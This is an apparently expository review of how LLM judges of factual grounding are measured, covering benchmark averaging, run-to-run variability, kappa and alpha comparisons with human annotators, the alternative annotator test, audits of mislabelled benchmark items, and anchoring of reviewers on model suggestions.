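LLM-AggreFact is a collection of 11 human-labelled datasets of claims and the documents that should support them. Its leaderboard score is the unweighted average of balanced accuracy across the datasets. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) ran the open model Qwen3-32B on all 11. It averaged 77.6%, but its scores ranged from 60.2% on ExpertQA (answers to questions written by experts) to 90.0% on REVEAL (steps from models' reasoning). Other models showed the same pattern, and the choice of dataset affected scores far more than the choice between capable models. On ExpertQA, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 57.5%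 and one with 405 billion scored 58.5%.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the ratio of grounded to ungrounded claims, so the ratio can't explain these differences. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give the figures needed to check this. GauntletScore, which their company sells, combines the verdicts of three models. The table shows its results on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Grounded, by human label | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
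|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 80% | 60.5 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| TofuEval, meetings | 81% | 88.1 | 72.7 | 80.4 |
| RAGTruth | 92% | 84.9 | 90.8 | 87.8 |
| LFQA | 59% | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| REVEAL | 23% | 96.0 | 85.3 | 90.6 |

ExpertQA and the TofuEval meeting summaries have almost the same share of grounded claims, but their scores are 20 points apart. REVEAL and RAGTruth have very different shares, and their scores are within three points. What varies is how hard the claims are to judge correctly. A claim can be hard because the error is subtle or because the label is doubtful, and balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish between these. (*FaithLens* (2025) uses a cleaned version of the benchmark because other researchers had found ambiguous and mislabelled items.)

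Newer judges have raised the average without changing this pattern. In November 2026, nimble-v4-max, a model that returns a probability instead of text, led the leaderboard with an average of 79.5%. The top six systems scored between 88.6% and 91.6% on REVEAL but between 59.0% and 60.6% on ExpertQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 60.9% on ExpertQA in the 2025 comparison. The labels or documents in ExpertQA may be partly responsible for the low scores, since such different judges all score about 60% on it.

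The plain average also gives small datasets a lot of influence. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 ungrounded claims, of which GauntletScore caught 33. Catching one more would have raised its overall average by 0.08 points, which is more than its 0.06-point lead over nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson report a 95% interval about two points wide and treat the two systems as tied.

Pooling all the claims into one table would avoid this, but the class ratio would then affect the score again. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested Jev, another model that returns probabilities, on 45 claims from each of the 11 datasets. The same verdicts gave a balanced accuracy of 73.3% when averaged over datasets and 79.3% when pooled. More than half of the 198 ungrounded claims came from three datasets, so pooled specificity mostly reflects how hard those three are. AggreFact-CNN,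 where checkers miss many errors, supplied only seven.

On the same claims, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 73.8%, practically the same as Jev. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the ungrounded claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra. That is a good reason to prefer Astra for keeping ungrounded claims away from users, although it cost 187 times as much to run.

Comparing F1 scores confuses class ratio with difficulty even more. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) used GPT-5-mini to find ungrounded sentences in several datasets. Its F1 was 0.49 on FaithBench and 0.89 on an older set of summaries. Class ratio explains part of this gap, because about 91% of the older summaries contain errors, so a detector can score well by flagging nearly everything. PsiloQA, a small classifier that does this, scored 0.91 on the older set, slightly above GPT-5-mini, but only 0.39 on FaithBench. GPT-5-mini beat PsiloQA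 by ten points on FaithBench and was the best of the seven detectors tested, which is better evidence that it can judge those summaries than its F1 alone.

### Running the same judge three times

A judge's verdicts can change from one run to the next, even when the examples and labels stay the same. Language models usually choose each word partly at random (called sampling), so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured this on SummaC, the six datasets of summaries that Laban and colleagues gathered, by running three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings.

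| Judge | Agreement between runs (alpha) | Balanced accuracy, single run (mean ± standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Alpha is 1 when runs always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. For a judge that calls half of the summaries grounded, an alpha of 0.79 means that two runs disagree on about 11% of all summaries, and an alpha of 0.33 means that they disagree on about a third. Qwen's balanced accuracy nevertheless barely changed between runs, because about as many verdicts changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A stable score therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular summary will get the same verdict in another run.

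Taking the majority verdict of three runs added between 1.2 and 2.5 points. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the majority scored higher than the best single run. The gains are small because voting helps only with summaries on which the judge's verdict varies between runs but is usually right. If a judge has a 70% chance of being right about a summary on each run, the majority of three independent runs is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%. If the chance is only 30%, voting lowers it to 22%, and if the judge makes the same mistake every time, voting changes nothing.

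Turning sampling off made the verdicts repeatable but no more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it hurts performance, and it does lower the score by 1.4 to 3 points compared with the majority verdict across runs. The loss is only 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average single run, which is no more than about one standard deviation between runs. A developer who can run the judge only once per response therefore loses little by turning sampling off, but the resulting perfect agreement between runs is not evidence that the verdicts are right.

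## Judge's Verdict: comparing judges with human annotators

The best judges reach a balanced accuracy of about 60% on ExpertQA, which could be due to poor judges or doubtful labels. Measuring how often people agree with each other on the same examples helps separate these explanations. If two careful annotators often disagree, a judge that disagrees with them about as often may be no worse than another person. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz et al., 2025) compared 54 models with human annotators in this way.

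### The study

Han and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia collected 1,994 examples from six benchmarks, which range from reading comprehension to questions about company filings. Four models wrote the answers, some with the relevant documents and some without them. Three trained annotators scored each answer against a reference answer, so the scores measure whether an answer was correct, not whether the documents supported it. They gave an answer 1 if it fully answered the question, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it failed to or conflicted with the facts.

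Each judge scored every answer twice, with the texts in a different order each time, and Han and colleagues averaged the two scores. They then applied two filters. First, a judge's scores had to correlate at 0.80 or higher with the average of the three human scores, and 36 of the 54 judges passed. Second, the judge's kappa with the annotators had to be at least about as high as the annotators' kappa with each other, and 27 of the 36 passed.

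### High correlation with the wrong scores

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose people score five answers 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and a lenient judge scores them 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. The correlation is 0.87, high enough to pass the first filter. But the judge and the people agree on only one of the five answers, so kappa is −0.11, and the judge's average score is 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the people.

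No judge in the study was this far off. Among the 36 that passed the correlation filter, the lowest kappa was 0.71. The correlation filter made no difference to the outcome, because all 18 judges that failed it had kappas far too low to pass the second filter. Han and colleagues are right that correlation alone is not enough, as shown by the nine judges, including GPT-4o, that passed the correlation filter and failed the second.

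### Placing a judge within the human spread

Three annotators form three pairs, each with its own kappa. Han and colleagues take the mean and standard deviation of these three values. They also calculate the judge's kappa with each annotator separately and average the results. The judge's z-score is

z = (judge's average kappa − human mean) / human standard deviation

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if its z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if its z is above 1. Twenty-three judges were human-like and four were super-consistent. The highest was Mixtral 8x22B, with a kappa of 0.813 and a z of 1.45.

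A judge is "super-consistent" if it agrees with individual annotators more than they agree with each other. The term does not refer to giving the same verdict on repeated runs. Han and colleagues suggest that such judges could be more reliable than people, or could be missing subtleties that people reasonably disagree about. Their data cannot show which is true. Both are possible because a judge that always predicted the majority label would look super-consistent whether or not the majority was right.

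The boundaries between these groups are much less certain than the labels suggest. A standard deviation calculated from three numbers is very imprecise. With this formula, the three human pairs' squared z-scores always add to 3, so at least one pair of annotators must fall outside the "human-like" range. Small differences also matter near the boundary. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754, because their z-scores used different standard deviations.

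The reported human baseline also doesn't match the z-scores. Han and colleagues give the mean human kappa as 0.801, but a judge with a kappa of 0.780 has a z-score of almost exactly zero, which implies a human mean of about 0.78. They write that the human average changes with the judge in the group, which may explain the difference, although their formula for the average includes only human pairs. With a mean of 0.801 and the typical standard deviation implied by the published scores, about 0.025, only about 13 judges would be human-like and none would be super-consistent.

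The ranking by kappa does not depend on these choices and is the more useful result. The comparison behind it is also sound, because Han and colleagues compared the judge with individual annotators, just as they compared the annotators with each other.

### A majority is less noisy than one person

Many validations instead measure how well the judge agrees with the majority label and compare that with how well individual annotators agree with each other, which favors the judge. Suppose half of the responses are grounded, and each annotator labels any response correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Chance agreement is 0.5, so their kappa is 0.64.

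If three annotators are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, their majority is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 0.972. A judge that is also right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agrees with this majority on 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028, or 87.8%, of the responses, which gives a kappa of 0.76. The kappa between two of the annotators is only 0.64, so comparing the two values makes the judge look more accurate than an annotator, although they are equally accurate.

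Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, made this comparison for a judge that checks proposed scientific laws against a list of requirements. The judge's kappa with the majority of five experts was 0.82. Pairs of experts had kappas from 0.82 to 0.91, with a mean of 0.87, so Huang and colleagues concluded that the judge agreed with people about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But under the assumptions in the example above, a sixth expert as accurate as the other five would have a kappa of about 0.93 with their majority, so the judge was probably less reliable than a typical expert.

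*SciGen-Verifier* (2026), on checking scientific images, makes a different mismatched comparison. Its judges had kappas of 0.79 and 0.76 on examples where three experts were unanimous, and the paper treats the experts' own kappa of 0.83 as the ceiling. But the experts agree on every unanimous example by definition, so the ceiling there is 1. Leaving out disputed examples also makes the task easier for the judges.

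The choice of human reference can change a judge's score substantially. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of examples but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

### DocScope's annotators and judges

*Krippendorff's alpha*, which Bao and colleagues used for FaithBench's annotators, equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 0.61 means annotators disagreed 39% as often as they would have by chance.

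*DocScope* (May 2026), a benchmark for answering questions about long PDF documents, had human annotators decide whether facts that models had extracted were consistent with the evidence in the document. The annotators' alpha was 0.61. Four of the five judges tested had kappas between 0.77 and 0.79 with the human majority, and Qwen3.6-Plus had 0.88. Compared with the annotators' alpha, these figures make the judges look much more reliable than people.

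The paper also reports a "majority agreement rate" of 91.8% for the annotators, which allows a better comparison. This appears to be the share of individual labels that matched the majority. The four judges matched the majority on 90.7% to 91.5% of the facts, so by this measure they were no better than the average annotator.

This comparison slightly favors the annotators, because each annotator's vote helps decide the majority. The published rates are consistent with three annotators per fact. If those annotators made errors independently and at the same rate, an equally accurate fourth would match the majority on about 89% of the facts, for a kappa of about 0.73. The four judges therefore seem slightly better than one annotator, by about 0.05 rather than the 0.17 that a direct comparison with alpha suggests. Qwen3.6-Plus still has a clear lead.

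DocScope shows the same effect for judges with an easier task, checking final answers. The annotators' alpha was 0.89, and by the same calculation a fourth annotator would have a kappa of about 0.94. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.92 to 0.95, so they were about as good as one person.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares a judge and a person with the same group of annotators, instead of comparing the judge with a majority and the person with another person. At least three people label the examples. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that person does.

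Suppose annotators A, B and C label 100 responses, and the test leaves out A. On each response, A's score is the share of B and C who chose A's label, and the judge's score is the share who chose the judge's label. The two scores are equal on 80 responses, the judge's is higher on 8, and A's is higher on 12. The judge therefore does at least as well as A on 88% of the responses, and A does at least as well as the judge on 92%.

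A is ahead by four percentage points, but the judge is much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues therefore subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the human result. The judge beats A if the data reject the hypothesis that

judge's rate ≤ A's rate − ε

The test is a paired t-test because both rates come from the same responses. Its statistic is (0.04 − ε) divided by the standard error, which is about 0.045. The statistic is −3.6 with ε = 0.2, so the judge wins. With ε = 0.1, it is −1.3 and the judge does not win, because 100 responses are too few to rule out a true gap of ten points.

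Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Experts get the largest allowance because they are the most expensive to hire. This is reasonable as a budgeting rule, but it lets a judge fall further behind human annotators in the fields where mistakes may be most serious. Calderon and colleagues allow researchers to choose another value if they justify it.

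After testing the judge against each annotator, researchers adjust the p-values with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. This limits the expected proportion of wins that are false, even when the tests are dependent, as they are here because the same people appear in all of them. The judge passes overall if it beats at least half of the annotators, so it must beat two in the smallest permitted panel of three.

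The t-test needs at least 30 examples. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 were usually enough when ε was 0.2, and 100 to 150 were typical when it was 0.1. They tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine, at least one model passed with some prompt.

The test assumes that the examples are a random sample of those the judge will label, and that the annotators are competent. It also requires the annotators to label many of the same examples. Most importantly, it uses the other annotators' labels as a substitute for the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, the best judge by their measure always predicts the majority vote. Such a judge would repeat any mistake that most annotators share.

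### A judge that reads nothing can pass

If most responses are grounded, the cost allowance can be large enough for a useless judge to pass. Suppose 90% of responses are grounded and each of three annotators labels 95% of responses correctly. A judge that always answers "grounded" would score lower than the omitted annotator on 8.6% of responses and higher on 4.1%. The 4.5-point difference is well within an allowance of 20 points, so the judge would usually pass with 100 responses.

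Calderon and colleagues found something similar on SummEval, where people rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including factual consistency. For consistency, 89% of the human ratings were 5. A small Mistral model passed the test on this quality, and only that model also gave mostly fives. The others gave a 5 about 30% of the time. Yet across all of SummEval, Mistral's ratings had a correlation of just 0.12 with the human ratings. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, which makes sense for most grounding datasets because ungrounded responses are rarer and more important to catch.

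*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor from some of the same researchers, largely avoids this problem by using alpha, which adjusts for chance. It repeatedly resamples the examples and draws three human labels for each one. It calculates alpha for these labels, then recalculates it with one of the three replaced by the judge's label. The judge passes if, in at least about 95% of the resamples, alpha falls by less than a set margin, which by default is 10% of the gap between the human alpha and 1.

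In the example with 90% grounded responses, the human alpha would be 0.61, and replacing one annotator with the judge that always answers "grounded" would lower it to 0.26. The largest allowed drop is 0.04, so the judge would fail.

The new method also works when different people label different examples, as often happens with crowd workers. In simulations with 100 examples, it passed 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 real datasets, giving each model only the types of data it could handle. With step-by-step prompts, 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed.

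One dataset, of labelled photographs, includes the correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picked accurate judges. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, eight passed. The 36 less accurate combinations all failed. This is good evidence that the test works when annotators are usually right, as they were on 94% of these photographs. It is weaker evidence for tasks such as spotting subtle ungrounded claims, where annotators may often be wrong.

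### Passing against annotators who disagree

A judge can also pass because the human annotators it is compared with are unreliable. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) describe a case from their company, which sells a search service for scientific papers. Three biomedical experts and two judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and Jev, decided whether answers stated the claims a good answer should contain. With ε at 0.2, both judges beat all three experts in the alternative annotator test. The average kappa with an individual expert was 0.59 for Sonnet 5 and 0.55 for Jev, compared with 0.48 between two experts.

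This compares individuals with individuals, so the judges' lead isn't an effect of the majority vote. But the experts' alpha was only 0.53 on whether an answer stated a claim. Before collecting the labels, Dorm and Vesterbacka had decided not to call a judge adequate unless this alpha was at least 0.80, Krippendorff's recommended standard. They therefore described the results only as agreement with a noisy panel.

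Krippendorff's standard for tentative conclusions is 0.667, so DocScope's 0.61 also falls short, although the paper calls its annotators' agreement acceptable. Omar and colleagues recommend their test whenever alpha is at least 0.2. An alpha of 0.2 shows that the annotators share some signal, which is enough to test whether a judge preserves it, but is far too low to treat their majority label as a reliable answer key.

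### What a pass permits

Passing either test supports using the judge in place of one annotator on similar examples, but not in place of the whole panel. In the earlier example, each annotator was right 90% of the time and the majority of three was right 97.2%. A judge that was also right 90% of the time would be a fair substitute for any one annotator, but using it alone would raise the error rate from 2.8% to 10%.

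The judge could also be wrong about how many responses are grounded. Suppose that half of the responses are grounded and that each annotator has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. A judge with a sensitivity of 1.0 and a specificity of 0.8 is right just as often, and it would pass both tests with a large enough sample. On average, an annotator would call 50% of the responses grounded, while the judge would call 60% grounded. Neither test detects this difference, since both measure only how often labels agree.

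## Checking the human labels again

Mistakes in the majority labels count against any judge that gets those examples right. Voting removes many mistakes if annotators make them independently. In the earlier example, three annotators each erred on 10% of responses, but their majority erred on 2.8%. Now suppose all three are wrong together on 5% of responses and make independent errors on the rest, so that each still errs 10% of the time. The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time, and extra annotators can never bring the rate below 5%. If all three always miss the same subtle errors, voting does not help.

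*Cited but Unused* (2026) contains a real example. An automatic procedure labelled whether a model took its answers from the supplied passages or from memory, and three people judged 120 of the answers without seeing those labels. Individually, they agreed with the procedure on 81.7%, 78.0% and 76.9% of the answers. If their disagreements had been independent, their majority would have agreed with it on about 89%, but the majority agreed on only 82.8%. In 18 of the majority's 20 disagreements, the majority thought the answer came from memory and the procedure traced it to the passage. The paper attributes this to people taking plainly false answers for the model's own mistakes, even when the answers faithfully repeated the passage. Annotators who label grounding could make the same mistake when a source contains a false statement.

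### A perfect judge with an F1 of 0.78

Suppose 20 of 100 responses are ungrounded. The annotators miss 6 of them and wrongly flag 2 grounded responses, so the majority labels mark 16 responses as ungrounded, 14 of them correctly. The table compares three judges by F1 for the ungrounded class.

| Judge | F1 against the labels | F1 against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0.78 | 1.00 |
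| Flags only the 14 ungrounded responses that the annotators found | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Copies every label, including the mistakes | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The perfect judge flags 20 responses. The annotators also flagged 14 of them, so its precision is 14/20 and its recall is 14/16. Scoring against the labels ranks the three judges in the reverse of their correct order. A developer who saw only these scores would choose the judge that misses the same errors as the annotators.

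### Re-reading the disputed examples

Checking every label again takes a lot of work, so auditors usually run models over a benchmark and re-read only the examples where the models and the labels disagree. Wei and colleagues did this in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SAFE, a system that checks single facts with Google searches. SAFE agreed with 72% of about 16,000 human labels from FActScore. The researchers checked 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. If those 100 were typical, at least a fifth of the human labels were wrong (28% × 76% = 21%). However, the original annotators decided whether Wikipedia supported each fact, while Wei and colleagues consulted the whole web. A true fact missing from Wikipedia could therefore count as a human error even though the annotator answered the original question correctly.

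Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, asked reviewers the original question and hid more from them. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets in TRUE and combined the verdicts of four models, each with four prompts. Two of the researchers then judged every example on which the combined verdict differed from the original label, without seeing the verdict or the label. In one example, "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labeled ungrounded, although the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The share of wrong labels ranged from 6% in a paraphrase dataset to 21% in a dialogue dataset. When the models were more than 95% confident in the opposite label, over two thirds of the original labels were wrong.

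In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Four models judged each example and explained their verdicts. When a verdict contradicted the label, three model-based checks tested whether the explanation was complete, coherent and sound. Only examples that passed all three went to two researchers, who read the explanation and decided whether it was correct and whether the example was debatable.

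In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) did a similar audit of two sets of news summaries from TRUE. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave a verdict with a reason and quoted the first unsupported span they found, if any. Two of the researchers then re-judged disputed summaries and could see the original label and both models' output as they did so. The table gives the results of all three audits, with some counts calculated from published percentages.

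| Audit | Examples | Disputed examples re-read | Labels overturned | Reviewers saw the models' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | 640 | 182 | 84 | no |
| Seo and colleagues | 1,749 | 344 | 117, and 159 found ambiguous | yes |
| Atasoy and colleagues, QAGS-C | 235 | 41 | 22 | yes |
| Atasoy and colleagues, SummEval | 1,600 | 100 of 242 | 78 | yes |

Of the 78 overturned SummEval labels, 56 changed from grounded to ungrounded. SummEval counts a summary as grounded only if all three experts gave it the top score for consistency, so all three must have missed the supposed error in each of the 56. If each expert independently missed 10% of ungrounded summaries, all three would miss only one in a thousand. Either the experts tended to miss the same errors or the reviewers were stricter than the experts. The second is a serious possibility because the reviewers applied their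 own definitions of hallucination.

Seo and colleagues' corrections mostly went the other way. Their ExpertQA sample began with 50 grounded and 50 ungrounded examples and ended with 57 grounded, 29 ungrounded and 14 ambiguous, so at least 21 of the 100 labels were wrong or debatable. This helps explain why even the best judges reach a balanced accuracy of only about 60% on ExpertQA, but it probably isn't the only reason, since those judges disagree with about 40% of the labels.

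### Corrected labels change the rankings

Nahum and colleagues scored nine models with the old and new labels. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and it moved from third place to first by ROC AUC. DeBERTa-v3, a small classifier trained on other examples from the same datasets, fell from second place to eighth. This may be because it had learned some of the annotators' mistakes from its training labels, like the judge that copies every label. In Seo and colleagues' comparison, MiniCheck, another small classifier, fell from second to fifth of nine, behind o1 and two other larger models that it had beaten on the original labels.

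Part of the large models' gain is built into this kind of audit. A label can change only if the models dispute it, and with two classes it can change only to the models' verdict, so their agreement with the labels cannot fall. In Nahum and colleagues' audit, the combined verdict matched 458 of the 640 labels before the review and 542 afterwards, a rise from 72% to 85%. GPT-4 was one of the four models behind that verdict, so it benefited too. The accuracy of GPT-4o, which was not one of the four, still rose from 74% to 83%. This is better evidence that the new labels are more accurate, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o probably make some of the same mistakes. To avoid the built-in gain, Seo and colleagues left the four models that had disputed the labels out of their ranking.

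### The same judge with an F1 of 4 and of 85

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Their labels record whether a statement is medically correct, without reference to a particular source text. They split 541 answers into sections and analysed the 1,741 sections in which annotators agreed there was a claim to check. The first annotators were medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers. They unanimously found an error in only six sections.

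GPT-5 then judged the same sections, and 834 went to adjudication, nearly all because annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. Medical experts reviewed these sections using their training and experience, and fact-checkers separately looked for published evidence. The experts found errors in 692 and the fact-checkers in 596. The table shows how GPT-5's original verdicts score against three sets of labels, with "error" as the positive class.

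| Labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotators, unanimous sections only | 2 | 83 | 4 |
| With medical experts' decisions added | 90 | 71 | 80 |
| With fact-checkers' decisions added | 90 | 80 | 85 |

A developer who had only the first set of labels would have rejected GPT-5 for raising constant false alarms. According to the adjudicated labels, nine in ten of its alarms were correct, and an individual annotator in the first round had found only about a fifth of the errors. GPT-5 also missed errors that annotators had caught, so it could not simply replace the annotators.

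The adjudicated labels are also far from certain. Two medical experts reviewing the same section agreed 81% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. The experts' alpha was only 0.05, partly because they found errors almost everywhere, which makes chance agreement very high. Cecil and Freedman therefore advise against treating one adjudicator's decision as the truth.

GPT-5 also had an advantage because its own verdicts helped decide which sections got a second look. Cecil and Freedman ran it nine more times and scored those verdicts against the same labels. Median precision fell from 90 to 82 with the experts' labels and to 81 with the fact-checkers', and recall fell by 4 and 6 points, respectively. When a new run finds a real error in a section that no one adjudicated, it counts as a false alarm. A benchmark built this way is therefore somewhat unfair to every later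 judge.

The low recall of the first annotators does not seem unique to this dataset. Cecil and Freedman applied their method to MedExpert, an existing dataset about pregnancy and mental health. Medical experts reviewed sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the original annotators had not, and confirmed an error in 78% of them. But the original annotators may not have been looking for some of these errors, such as the wrong category for a cheese, because MedExpert focuses on potential harm to patients.

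### Errors that no one disputes

An audit of disagreements cannot find an error that the judge and the annotators both missed. Take the judge from the earlier example that flags only the 14 ungrounded responses the annotators found. It disagrees with the labels only on the two responses that the annotators wrongly flagged. When reviewers re-read those two and correct the labels, the judge's measured F1 rises from 0.93 to 1.00. The judge still misses 6 of the 20 ungrounded responses and its true F1 is still 0.82, so correcting the labels has moved its measured F1 further from the true value.

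Most labels in these audits never got a second look. No one re-read 458 of Nahum and colleagues' 640 examples or 1,405 of Seo and colleagues' 1,749. To estimate how many labels are wrong overall, auditors need a random sample of the undisputed ones as well:

share of wrong labels = disputed share × error rate among disputed labels + undisputed share × error rate among undisputed labels

In Nahum and colleagues' data, disputed labels that were wrong make up 13.1% of all labels. If 5% of the undisputed labels were also wrong, the overall error rate would rise by 3.6 percentage points. Re-reading 60 undisputed examples and finding no mistakes wouldn't rule this out, because the 95% confidence interval for the error rate among undisputed labels would still extend to 6%.

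*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes such a check. Its reviewers worked without seeing the benchmark's labels. From a set of 990 items, they judged every item that Jev or GPT-6 Astra got wrong according to the labels, along with a control sample that both models got right. On the items from JudgeBench, a benchmark for comparing responses, the reviewer sided with Astra in 57 of the 69 disagreements between the models and with Jev in one. Mixing control items in with the disputed ones also keeps reviewers from assuming that every example has something wrong with it.

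Planting errors is another way to find mistakes that both the annotators and the model judge miss. Cecil and Freedman asked a model to insert a factual error into 140 of their answers. They sent 35 sections to adjudication because they expected an error there and neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had found one. Planting errors takes less work than re-reading everything, but errors that a model makes on request may be easier or harder to spot than its ordinary ones.

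### Adjudicators who see the model's answer

Models' quotations and reasons can help an adjudicator find a real error, but they can also persuade the adjudicator to accept a weak objection. In Atasoy and colleagues' audit, at least one model had quoted an error in 101 of the 141 disputed summaries, and the reviewers called 94 of those ungrounded. In the other 40, the original label was "ungrounded" but neither model had found an error, and the reviewers called only 13 ungrounded. The models may have been right in most cases, but the original labels came without quotations, so a reviewer had to search the whole summary for the error that an annotator had seen.

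If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussing a summary, Atasoy and colleagues also counted the models' votes, taking the majority of five labels: the reviewers' two, the models' two and the original. The reviewers' votes cancelled out, so whenever the models agreed with each other, their verdict became the new label. Accuracy against labels decided this way therefore partly measures the models' agreement with their own votes.

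Cecil and Freedman's medical experts judged each section before and after reading comments from the annotators and GPT-5. At first, 65% of their verdicts were "error", 22% were "no error" and 12% were "needs research". After they read the comments, 85% were "error". Nearly all of the "needs research" verdicts changed, as did about a third of the "no error" ones. Some of these changes must be improvements, since a "needs research" verdict meant that the expert needed more information. But the final label counted an error if the expert reported one at either stage, so the comments could add errors to the labels but not remove them.

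Two experiments compared annotators who saw a model's suggestions with annotators who did not. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), agreement between expert annotators and a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when the experts could see its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. Suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. Scoring the model against those labels raised its F1 by as much as 0.56 for some categories. The effect may be smaller for grounding, because reviewers can check a quoted span against the source. Still, the experiments are a good reason to distrust a model's score on labels that people chose after seeing its answers.

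Nahum and colleagues' procedure mostly avoids this problem. Their two reviewers agreed on 76% of examples when working alone and on 93% after discussing their differences. One reviewer may have talked the other into a mistake, but neither had seen the models' verdicts. If a model's explanation is too useful to hide, adjudicators can record a verdict first, then read arguments for both labels and change their verdict in either direction.

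### Labels for a different question

A label can also be correct for one question and wrong for another. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two rules for grading an answer to a general-knowledge question against a short reference answer:

- *Reference faithfulness* rejects the answer if the reference does not support every claim in it.
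- *Factual correctness* rejects the answer if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific claim, such as a date or a name, is false.

If an answer adds a true detail that the short reference lacks, such as the year a book came out, it fails under reference faithfulness but passes under factual correctness.

Valjakka and colleagues had one person label 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.81. Of the 900 answers, 499 were labelled correct and 401 incorrect. They then gave several judges a prompt for each rule. The table shows each judge's total errors across the three models that wrote the answers.

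| Judge | Prompt | Correct answers rejected (of 499) | Incorrect answers accepted (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | reference faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | factual correctness | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | reference faithfulness | 255 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | factual correctness | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | reference faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | factual correctness | 54 | 58 |

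GPT-5.4 seems to have followed the faithfulness prompt literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar verdicts with either prompt. An entailment classifier, which can only apply the first rule, rejected 468 of the 499 correct answers. Valjakka and colleagues then varied the rule and the structure of the prompt separately with GPT-5-mini, and only changing the rule made a detectable difference. Removing the extra details from answers cut the share of correct answers rejected from 52.9% to 23.2%.

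These rejections are mistakes only if the benchmark is meant to measure correctness. When the response must stick to a reference document, the faithfulness rule is the right one, and a good grounding judge would score badly against labels for factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues criticize only benchmarks that are presented as measuring correctness but labeled for faithfulness, or the reverse.

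Audits can change the question in the same way. Wei and colleagues checked claims against the whole web instead of Wikipedia, and Cecil and Freedman took a broader view of medical errors than MedExpert's annotators. An overturned label should be counted as a human mistake only if the reviewer and the original annotator applied the same rule.

### Examples with more than one reasonable label

Some disagreements remain even when everyone applies the same rule. Seo and colleagues classed 159 examples, 9.1% of their sample, as ambiguous. In one, the source and the claim use "United" and "Red Devils" for what is probably the same football club, Manchester United. A reader who knows the nickname would call the claim grounded, but another careful reader might not. Other examples are ambiguous because of rounding, vague wording or a document that gives only part of a person's name.

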